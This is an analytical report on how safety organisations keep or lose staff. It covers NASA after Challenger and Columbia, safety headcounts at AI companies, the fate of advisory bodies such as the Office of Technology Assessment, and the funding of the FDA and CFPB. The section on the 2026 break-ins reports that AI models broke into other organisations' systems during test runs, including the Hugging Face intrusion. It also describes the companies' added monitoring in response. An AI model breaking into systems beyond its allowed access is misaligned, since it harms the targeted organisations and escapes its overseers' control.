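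NASA's existing safety panel did not help either. Congress had created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967. It was still meeting in 1986, but its members were mostly examining broad questions of management and do not seem to have looked at the design of the booster joint. A narrower panel on the safety of shuttle crews had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA merged it into another group in 1981, when the panel's chairman retired, and that group did not continue its work.

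### What NASA rebuilt

NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It created a safety office led by George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, who reported directly to the head of the agency. In a 1987 follow-up report, NASA said it had abolished the chief engineer's office and moved the relevant staff to Rodney. It had also taken reliability and quality work away from the engineering organisations at Marshall and Kennedy. Each centre had a new safety director who reported to the centre's director, and several astronauts had taken senior safety posts. NASA was also setting up a channel for employees and contractors to report a hazard to an independent agent if their managers did not respond.

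NASA expected the number of civil servants working on safety and quality to rise by about 24 per cent in 1987 and about 35 per cent in 1988. The total increase over the two years would be about 67 per cent if the second rise came on top of the first, or about 35 per cent if the second figure was measured from 1986. Both figures were forecasts from a preliminary analysis, and neither included contractors, who did much of the work. Even 35 per cent growth in two years is fast for a government agency. The grounding of the shuttles helped, because the new staff could settle in before the pressure of the launch schedule returned.

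### Columbia and the return of old habits

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch and damaged the heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident partly to the end of the Cold War. Without a space race against the Soviet Union, NASA could not get budget increases through the 1990s, but it did not reduce its ambitions to match. According to Warwick, who covered the board's report for FlightGlobal, NASA's shuttle budget and workforce fell by 40 per cent in that decade. The workforce figure covers everyone who worked on the shuttle, so safety staff may have been cut by more or less than that.

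The headquarters safety office founded after Challenger still existed in 2003 under a slightly different name, so a study that counts organisations, like Peters and Hogwood's, would have found no reversal. But the board, as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, concluded that the practices behind the Challenger accident had returned, including "a silent safety program, and schedule pressure".

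The board blamed the safety staff's dependence on the shuttle programme more than their numbers. It found in *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of its report, that they often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools for a fuller assessment. A shortage of staff does not fully explain this. The programme also still controlled much of the money for checking its own work. NASA had given the safety office a separate reporting line to top management in 1986, but had not made its funding independent to the same extent. When budgets tightened, the programme's managers could pay for less checking without abolishing any part of the safety organisation.

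The board therefore mostly recommended changes in who held authority. It called for an independent engineering body to control technical requirements and decide on exceptions to them, and for an independent safety programme. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board. The board had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone.

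NASA began setting up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, while the Columbia accident board was still at work. The Center is based at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. NASA headquarters funds it, not the flight programmes, so a programme manager who dislikes its conclusions cannot cut its budget. It runs its own tests and analyses of technical problems, including ones that worried engineers bring to it, and borrows specialists from across NASA, industry and universities.

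The Center was still working more than twenty years after its founding, although the shuttle retired in 2011. This is decent evidence that separate funding helps a safety body survive, but much weaker evidence that the Center prevented another accident. The shuttle flew 113 times through Columbia's last mission, with two losses, and then 22 more times without a loss. If the risk per flight had not changed, the chance of that would still have been about 68 per cent.

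### Counting safety staff at AI companies

NASA could say how many of its civil servants worked on safety. The AI companies generally do not disclose how many of their employees do, so a Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number in March 2026. The column, which Mint carried, reports that 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most about 3.4 per cent.

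Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. Its broad definition covered security and protecting users' mental health as well as making models behave as intended. It counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" if they seemed to do such work. It also included research fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults.

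OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low but declined to give their own, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" how many people have the daily job of reducing risks from advanced AI, because all its main teams do safety work.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It includes bug hunters and fellows, who are not permanent staff, and this inflates the count. But many engineers say little in public about their work, especially security work. If one in twenty of the remaining roughly 10,600 employees did safety work without listing it on their profiles, the total would be about 900 instead of 373.

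Definitions matter at least as much. Microsoft's count of more than 400, for example, includes people who work on responsible AI only part of the time. Glass.ai's count would be more useful if the firm repeated it every year with the same method, because a constant error would distort the trend less than the total for any one year. For now, it gives a rough picture of staffing before the summer's break-ins, which the companies could correct at any time.

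### The break-ins of 2026

Some safety staff protested publicly before the break-ins. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI early in the year, warned that the company was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. There is little sign that either resignation led to more safety staff.

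The attack on Hugging Face had more effect. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the intrusion, which Hugging Face had detected about a week earlier. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that other companies then disclosed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September Google said that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

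Google's case suggests that an accident has to become public before it changes much. The attack on Hugging Face also did little harm compared with NASA's accidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it hurt nobody and caused minimal economic damage. But he argued that a more capable group of AI agents with similar motives could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He wanted every leading AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it. Britain's government responded to the same incidents by promising its AI institute more money.

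Amodei's September essay gave the attack as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned with a similar warning, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. The main difference between the two men's positions, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), was that Amodei did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. His only promise that did not depend on what others did was to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

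| Date | Company | Measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | stopped some training of models meant for release | two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | held back its largest planned training run | open-ended when announced |
| August | OpenAI | expanded its monitoring of models | continuing cost |
| September | Anthropic | promised outside evaluators access like an employee's | continuing |
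| By 30 November | Anthropic | moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security | unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic | began moving more than 100 others | unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic | postponed the first stage of training its next model | at least six weeks |

### OpenAI: more computing power for safety

OpenAI's response relied more on computers than on people. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company said it had paused part of its training for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure and monitored more of what its models did. The monitoring increases the computing power needed for the same work by about 20% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests in which the attack on Hugging Face began, and the extra monitoring addresses that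 failure.

OpenAI has also reportedly shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to safety work. That share may include the monitoring, so the two figures should not be added. A promised share matters less than the computing power safety researchers actually get to use, as the Superalignment team found.

That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg that the company had slowed several training runs and gone through a very painful overhaul of its processes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He also called dividing up computing power the hardest problem at OpenAI, and said that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, or Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, decides where the research share goes.

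Safety researchers who need computing power have to ask executives whose other projects need it too, which is close to the arrangement the Rogers Commission criticised at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. After Challenger, NASA took safety staff out of the engineering organisations, whereas OpenAI merged safety with research in the month of the attack and reportedly closed its Preparedness team within weeks.

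The executives who allocate computing power may well be sympathetic to safety concerns. In September Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Late that month OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers there raised safety concerns, so people inside the company could still stop a launch. But three days later it dismissed three safety researchers. Whatever the merits of that dispute, OpenAI's safety work lost experienced people in the same months that its computing power increased.

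### Anthropic: staff moved from model-building teams

Anthropic announced the larger transfer of staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that train and run its models. On 30 November Amodei said that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January.

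Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, but the September essay had cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down. Both statements can be true if he meant that nothing new had gone wrong at Anthropic. In that case, the attack would have changed the company's general view of the danger, which led to the transfers four months later. Anthropic had also just found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, a good reason to want more security engineers even without a break-in.

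The percentage increase in safety staff is hard to determine. If Glass.ai's figure of 119 was right and had not changed since March, another 100 people would be an increase of 84 per cent, before counting the dozens who moved earlier. If Anthropic had 400 people on such work, the increase would be 25 per cent. The company could settle this by publishing the starting number.

The workload is growing as well. In November the evaluation group METR reviewed internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (summarised in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If safety work has to keep pace with that, a team would have needed to double in size over the year.

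Moving existing engineers is faster than hiring. They can start within days, while the European AI Office takes several months to hire one person. The engineers also know Anthropic's systems and how training goes wrong in practice. But many will be new to security or alignment research, so they probably won't match experienced colleagues at first.

Transfers are also easy to reverse, because a manager can send people back without dismissing anyone or announcing anything. Anthropic does not seem to have said how long its transferred staff will stay. Many came from the teams that train models, and the pre-training team presumably had less to do while the next model was on hold. Once training starts, their old managers will want them back. NASA's staff faced similar pressure when the shuttle returned to flight, but many of its new safety posts were permanent and in a separate office.

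Outside evaluators could in principle notice if a company quietly returned to its earlier level of safety staffing, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Checking how many people still work on safety would not require access to trade secrets, so Anthropic could let evaluators publish that number even if it kept its model designs from them.

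### Competition and public shareholders

NASA could ground the shuttle for 32 months because no American competitor could carry astronauts, but an AI company that stops can lose customers to a rival within weeks. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a joint slowdown.

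Anthropic published a prospectus in October, before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read it as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and as treating a slowdown as something for the whole industry. The prospectus also warned investors that Anthropic could lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Yet a month later the company postponed its next model on its own. This was more than it had promised, so it could stop holding back without breaking a promise.

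Competition for researchers can also help safety staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but such pressure is plausible while experienced researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. It would weaken if AI took over much of their work.

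The salaries of the transferred staff are unlikely to worry shareholders. Suppose 100 engineers cost $2 million each a year, or $200 million in total. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and at that rate the engineers would cost about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. Delaying a model costs far more, as does losing the work those engineers would otherwise have done on it. Investors are therefore more likely to press the company to meet launch dates, and to put pressure on safety staff when their findings would delay a release.

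Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued against going public yet because doing so during a major change in what models can do could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. He said OpenAI would wait until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models. But OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want a return and whose demands are harder for outsiders to see.

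So far, investors have not punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the postponement and the transfers. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the share price had been swinging widely. The company raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, its value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion.

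Anthropic also had to disclose more when it sold shares, and revealed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. US rules generally require a listed company to report how many people it employs, but not how many work on safety, so shareholders may never notice if the transferred engineers gradually return to their previous work.

Those shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to cut its safety staff either, because its founders keep most of the control through a special class of share. But if the founders change their minds, ordinary shareholders could not stop them from moving the engineers back. Amodei has said the delay will continue beyond January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety.

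## Which public bodies are closed for good

The EPA and the IRS could regain staff because they still existed when politicians wanted to expand them. Other public bodies lose all their staff, sometimes leaving only the law that created them. Political scientists disagree widely about how often this happens, and their data are poorest for small offices that only give advice. Two such offices, one American and one British, worked on questions similar to those the AI institutes now study, and neither still operates.

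### How often government bodies die

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, found that 148 of 175 US government organisations that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of 426 federal agencies founded after 1945 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives in The Wilson Quarterly.

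| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies followed | 175 that existed in 1923 | 426 founded from 1946 to 1997 |
| Ended | 27 by 1973 | 251 by the end of 1997 |
| Share ended | 15% | 59% |
| Average risk per year | about 0.3% | about 3.8% |

Half of a group of agencies would be gone after about 200 years at the first yearly rate, and after 18 years at the second.

Much of the difference comes from the samples. Kaufman compared the organisations that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that were founded and closed in between. Those on the 1923 list had already survived their early years, and all of them belonged to executive departments, which may make them harder to close than independent agencies. Lewis cites Kaufman's result as 27 closures among 421 bodies, or 6 per cent, but the 421 seem to include 246 bodies founded after 1923 and still open in 1973, none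 of which could have counted as a closure. Lewis's own sample includes agencies that opened and closed between two counts, though it could overstate how often agencies close if those founded since 1946 are less durable than older ones.

The answer also depends on what counts as an agency's death. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, and neither did moving a whole agency into a larger one. He counted the National Biological Service, which closed in 1995, as dead even though most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Wilson Quarterly gives the example of the Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973 and absorbed by the Economic Policy Board a year later. Because the 59 per cent figure includes agencies whose work continued elsewhere, it is too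 high as an estimate of permanent closure, and Lewis gives no separate count of agencies whose work stopped. Peters and Hogwood found that governments mostly replace bodies with others that do similar work.

By this definition, the American AI testing centre has stayed open through all its name changes. It would count as closed if the White House took over its staff, renamed it and gave it new duties, even if nobody lost a job.

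Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of organisational death rates and was surprised to find the highest average rate in the US federal government, ahead of private companies. The ranking depends on the definitions used, but it is hard to reconcile with the old belief that government agencies last for ever.

### What raises the risk

Lewis also estimated how political conditions affect an agency's risk of ending in a given year, if it has survived until then. The risk was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president at the agency's founding. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. The risk more than tripled if control had passed completely from one party to the other. A change of majority in the House of Representatives had little clear effect by itself.

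Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive decision. One reason is that abolishing them takes another law. But a body that can win a vote in Congress probably also has more support there, so the law may not account for the whole difference. The bill to put the American AI testing centre into law would move it into the safer group, but would not necessarily halve its risk of closure.

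Lewis found no clear difference between large and small agencies in how likely they were to be closed. The analysis used a separate line in the federal budget as a rough sign of a large agency, and using the size of the budget instead gave the same result.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) uses nearly the same data to study how an agency's age affects its risk of being closed. Anthony Downs had argued in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis instead expected politicians to wait at first, then close the agencies that turn out badly and leave the rest alone. They reasoned that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its occasional failures, and that replacing it is costly.

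The data fit this fairly well. The risk starts low, rises and then falls. The timing of the peak is less certain, because it is five years in the paper's summary and twelve in its conclusion, and the second and fifth years are indistinguishable in one of its models. The British and American AI institutes turned three in November 2026, so they have probably entered the years of highest risk. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the same pattern could also arise if an agency loses its original supporters before it finds new ones.

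Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were safer when the budget deficit was larger, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. They estimate that a deficit $100 billion smaller raised the yearly risk of closure by roughly half. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay, in moving its work elsewhere and in favours to win the necessary votes. The effect shrank and became statistically doubtful once they allowed for the number of new agencies founded each year. The data also come from a period when deficits were far smaller than today's, so the estimate is of little use for judging how safe an agency is now.

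These results apply only loosely to small advisory offices, because Lewis left out purely advisory bodies and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. The Office of Technology Assessment is in the data, but a unit of thirty policy advisers would probably not be.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely benefits and harms of new technologies before members had to vote on them. Members of both parties felt they depended too much on experts from the executive branch, who were often the ones asking for funding. The fullest account of what followed is the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The Service is an interested party, since some members of Congress had wanted it to take over OTA's work.

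The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents in 23 years. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set its policies. The board could order a study, and so could the director after consulting the board. Most members of Congress had to go through a committee chair. In the House, every chair was a Democrat until January 1995.

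The office was small. Its budget for fiscal year 1995 was $21.97 million, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), and a later cut reduced it to $21.3 million. Congress capped its staff at 143 employees from 1985, but OTA reported between 193 and 210 people in the early 1990s. The Congressional Research Service suggests that OTA had begun to include contractors, on whom it relied heavily, in its count.

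Of the critics' three main complaints, the one about speed was probably the fairest. A full study could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA also gave briefings and shorter papers, but a committee that needed a thorough answer in a month could not get one.

The complaint about bias centred on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, known as Star Wars. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, credited OTA with quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies, but accused one OTA division of putting discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, replied decades later that the technology clearly would not have worked as claimed, and that OTA had simply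 said so. Even if Holt is right, OTA's study of the shield made enemies. Many Republicans also resented OTA's expansion into subjects such as health care, according to Carpenter and Lewis.

The third complaint, that OTA duplicated other agencies' work, did the most damage. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's own budget, admitted in 1995 that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO) could do the same work. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator on OTA's board, disagreed. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes his remarks that 58 per cent of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4 per cent at GAO, and that GAO had relied on OTA for the scientific parts of its studies.

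Two other Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, backed a compromise that would have cut 50 of about 190 jobs and moved the rest of OTA into the Congressional Research Service. The House approved a transfer of functions, but a Senate committee objected that the merger would substantially harm the Research Service, whose methods were quite different. Congress closed OTA on the grounds that others could do its work, but it moved neither the staff nor the money and did not require any of the others to do that work.

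Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shut on 29 September 1995, according to its own *The OTA Legacy*. It cost less than 1 per cent of Congress's budget, so closing it saved little. However, the new Republican majority had promised to shrink Congress's own staff, and abolishing a whole agency was a visible way to begin. In the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, Robert Filner, a former Democratic congressman, said that the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "had to cut something" and that OTA lacked political support.

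OTA looked fairly safe on most of the statistical predictors. It had a founding law, it was 23 years old, the government was in deficit, and different parties held the White House and Congress. Control of the House had switched parties, but Lewis found that this alone had little effect. Party labels are also a crude guide here. Lewis's method would class President Clinton, a Democrat, as unfriendly to OTA because a Republican, Richard Nixon, was president when Congress created it, yet most of OTA's defenders were Democrats. The estimates mainly describe agencies in the executive branch, whereas OTA belonged to Congress, which could close it by leaving one item out of its own budget.

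### Thirty years of failed revivals

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it would only have to fund the office and appoint a new board to revive it. Members have tried repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service records attempts up to 2019, and Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) asked for funds in a letter.

| Year | Proposal | Amount | Result |
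|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | House bill | $20 million a year | no vote |
| 2007 | part of a Senate energy bill | $25 million a year | no vote |
| 2011 and 2014 | House amendments | $2.5 million | rejected |
| 2016 | House amendment | $2.5 million | rejected by 223 votes to 179 |
| 2017 | House amendment | $2.5 million | rejected |
| 2019 | House budget bill | $6 million | dropped from the final act |
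| 2025 | letter from House Democrats | $6 million | apparently not granted |

The sums were small. Even the $6 million that the House approved in 2019 was less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget, after adjusting for inflation. The $2.5 million amendments would have drawn on funds for Congress's own buildings. House support for a bill to modernise OTA has also declined, from 51 co-sponsors in the 2019–20 Congress to 31 in the next and 11 in the one after that, according to Duffany.

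A long closure eventually becomes an argument against reopening. In 2018 Congress ordered an outside study of its need for scientific advice from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises governments. The academy did not evaluate reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Panel member Michael McCord explained that Congress had chosen not to revive it for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether Congress would keep supporting a revived office.

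The Government Accountability Office (GAO) slowly built a partial replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It began with a pilot study of biometric border checks in 2002 and had published only 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019, 24 years after OTA closed, GAO created a science and technology team at Congress's direction. It planned to expand the team from 49 people to as many as 140, which might bring it close to OTA's size.

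By September 2025, GAO said it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019. It also publishes short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents. These are less open to the old complaint about slowness than OTA's reports, which ran from 100 to 300 pages. However, members of Congress have much less control over the GAO team than they had over OTA, which had its own board and budget line.

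The replacement depends on GAO's funding. In June 2025 GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that a House budget plan would force it to cut its staff by 63 per cent and curtail its scientific work. Congress evidently did not cut that much, because when a House committee proposed $611.9 million for GAO in 2026, Roll Call reported it as a 25 per cent cut, which implies an existing budget of about $816 million. The technology team could still shrink because of a dispute over GAO's audits that has nothing to do with technology.

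### Britain's data ethics unit

The British government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise on the ethics of data and AI, and renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in early 2024. The unit had about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff at the end of March 2024, according to Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. Murray, a minister in the technology department, told Parliament in October 2025 that the department had since disbanded the unit in a restructuring and spread its functions among other policy teams.

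The MP had asked how many people now did equivalent work, but Murray gave no number. He also gave no figure for the centre in March 2023, because it then belonged to another ministry. One change of ministry and one restructuring had therefore left outsiders unable to tell whether the government had cut this work or only rearranged it. OpenAI's dispersal of its safety teams caused a similar problem.

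The data ethics centre closed while the AI Security Institute was growing rapidly in the same department, so the closure was not part of a general retreat from AI. Ministers seem to have preferred testing for security risks to advising on ethics. The institute had left bias to other programmes in the department, and the centre had published a major review of bias in algorithms in 2020. The centre's former staff may still work on bias, but they no longer have a director who can speak for that work.

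### A small advisory body that came back

OTA and the British unit were both small, and neither could order anyone to do anything. An advisory office's reports can stop when it closes, but somebody has to take over a regulator's legal duties, as a new transport board did when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. Few people outside government depended on OTA or the British unit for money or permits, so few had a strong reason to lobby for them. In both cases, other offices could plausibly claim to do the same work.

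The features these closed bodies share support only limited conclusions, because many surviving bodies may have them too. Looking only at closures would repeat Kaufman's sampling problem in reverse.

The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies on fair and efficient procedures, such as how to run hearings or consult the public on new rules. It cannot impose its recommendations and is much smaller than OTA was. Congress ended its funding in the same year as OTA's and also left its founding law in place. Congress restored the Conference's funding in 2009, and it reopened in 2010. The House Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) still covered it.

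Being small and advisory therefore made both American bodies easy to close, but it does not explain why only the conference came back. Cost does not explain it either, since the repeated request for $2.5 million to restart OTA was about as modest as the conference's budget. The conference had better defenders, including the American Bar Association, which represents lawyers, and the Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, who often disagreed but both testified in its favour in 2004. It also made few enemies because its subject was dry, and no other agency had clearly taken over its work. OTA had offended supporters of a major weapons programme, and Congress had less reason to bring it back because GAO was doing similar work. One pair of cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

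Like OTA, the American AI testing centre is small and has no legal power, though it has supporters in both parties and in the industry. If the government comes to rely on private auditors, some of those supporters might accept them as a replacement for the centre, especially companies that would rather choose who examines their models.

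## Funding and legal protections for a regulator's staff

The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, but the office has had no staff since 1995 because Congress stopped funding it. Legislators who want an agency to outlast its first supporters therefore need more than a founding law. They can fund it through fees on the companies it regulates, keep its funding outside the yearly budget, limit who may dismiss its staff, or let outsiders sue when it neglects its duties. American agencies have had such protections for decades, but the Trump administration has strained most of these protections since 2025.

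### Drug companies pay for reviewers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States, and by the early 1990s its decisions often took more than two years. Companies were losing sales, people with AIDS and other fatal illnesses were angry about the delay, and Congress did not want to pay for more reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced fee funding, which means paying for a regulator through charges on the firms it oversees instead of general taxation. In return, the FDA promised to finish most reviews by a deadline, at first twelve months for a standard application and six for an urgent one. By fiscal year 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data, plus yearly charges for its approved drugs.

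Fees can easily replace tax money, since a legislature may respond to an agency collecting $50 million in fees by cutting its tax funding by the same amount. Congress guarded against this with a condition, often called a trigger. The FDA may collect the drug fees in a given year only if Congress appropriates at least as much tax money for the agency's salaries and expenses as in a base year, now 1997, adjusted for inflation. A second condition requires the FDA to keep spending tax money on drug review at the base-year level, so that the fees add to that spending.

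Suppose an agency gets $100 million from taxes and $50 million from fees, and a trigger lets it collect the fees only if Congress provides at least $95 million in tax money. If Congress cuts the tax money to $90 million, it saves $10 million but the agency loses $60 million. A legislator looking for a modest saving will therefore stop at $95 million. The trigger doesn't deter someone who wants to cripple the agency, because it makes a small cut do far more damage.

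The fees enlarged the review staff. GAO reported in 2002 that it had grown by 77 per cent in eight years, from about 1,300 full-time equivalents to about 2,300. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Some of the money for the staff growth came from other parts of the FDA. Ordinary appropriations did not keep up with rising pay, and the trigger stopped managers from letting drug review shrink, so they cut back other FDA work.

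For the first ten years, the FDA also could not use the fees to monitor drugs for side effects after they went on sale. Congress loosened this rule in 2002 and dropped its remaining limits in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Companies gain more directly from a quick approval than from the discovery of a side effect, and the original law funded only the work that benefited them more directly.

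The deadlines may have harmed drug safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), found that once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a later warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times.

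The first of these figures is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and its plausible range runs from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longest to review. Still, a regulator that promises speed to the people who pay it could plausibly rush its decisions, and an AI testing body, with only weeks for each test, would be under more pressure than the FDA.

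### The FDA layoffs of 2025

Funding an agency through fees does not legally protect its staff from dismissal. In February 2025 the administration dismissed probationary staff at the FDA, including many reviewers of medical devices. A similar fee paid most of these reviewers' salaries, so dismissing them saved taxpayers little. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, asked the government to reconsider, and within days the FDA invited many of the reviewers back.

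The larger cut began on 1 April, when the health department set out to dismiss about 3,500 of the FDA's nearly 20,000 employees. It exempted reviewers and inspectors, but those who left included policy specialists and administrators who had kept reviews moving. In June the FDA told KalVista, a company waiting for a decision on a drug for a hereditary swelling disease, that it would miss the deadline because of its heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the drug in early July. The FDA's drug centre approved 46 new drugs over the whole year, compared with 50 in 2024.

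On this evidence, fee funding protected reviewers reasonably well but was rather bad at protecting the staff around them. The number of approvals does not show whether reviews were as careful as before, and safety problems with a drug approved in 2025 may take years to appear.

Even with fees, the FDA still depended on the yearly budget. When much of the government shut down for six weeks that autumn, reviewers could keep working on existing applications using leftover fees. They could not accept new applications that required a fee, because Congress had not yet passed the law allowing the FDA to collect it.

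### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money

Congress went further when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending, after the 2008 financial crash. The bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve, the central bank, for whatever is "reasonably necessary", up to a cap based on the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, as Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) explains. The bureau therefore does not need Congress to vote on its funding each year.

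Payday lenders' trade groups argued that this violated the constitution, which allows the government to spend only money that Congress has appropriated. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation law need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it, and that the CFPB's law did both.

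That ruling protected the bureau from outsiders, but its funding still depends on a director who wants the money. In February 2025 President Trump put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge of the CFPB, and Vought requested no money for the next quarter. In November the Justice Department advised that the bureau could not legally draw funds. The law lets the Federal Reserve pay out of its "combined earnings", which the department interpreted to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses.

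Three community groups sued. According to Mondaq's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue To Ask Federal Reserve For Funds*, the judge held that "earnings" meant revenue and that the administration had acted "arbitrarily, capriciously and contrary to law". National Law Review reported that Vought then requested $145 million for the quarter but said he still disagreed with the court.

In July 2025, meanwhile, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's expenses to 6.5 per cent, according to Orrick's *GAO issues report on status of CFPB's reorganization efforts*. This reduced the most the bureau could draw by 46 per cent but did not, in the end, require layoffs. The bureau's chief financial officer later told a court that it could keep its existing staff indefinitely under the lower cap if costs grew no faster than wages generally. One reason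 was that so many people had already left.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's people

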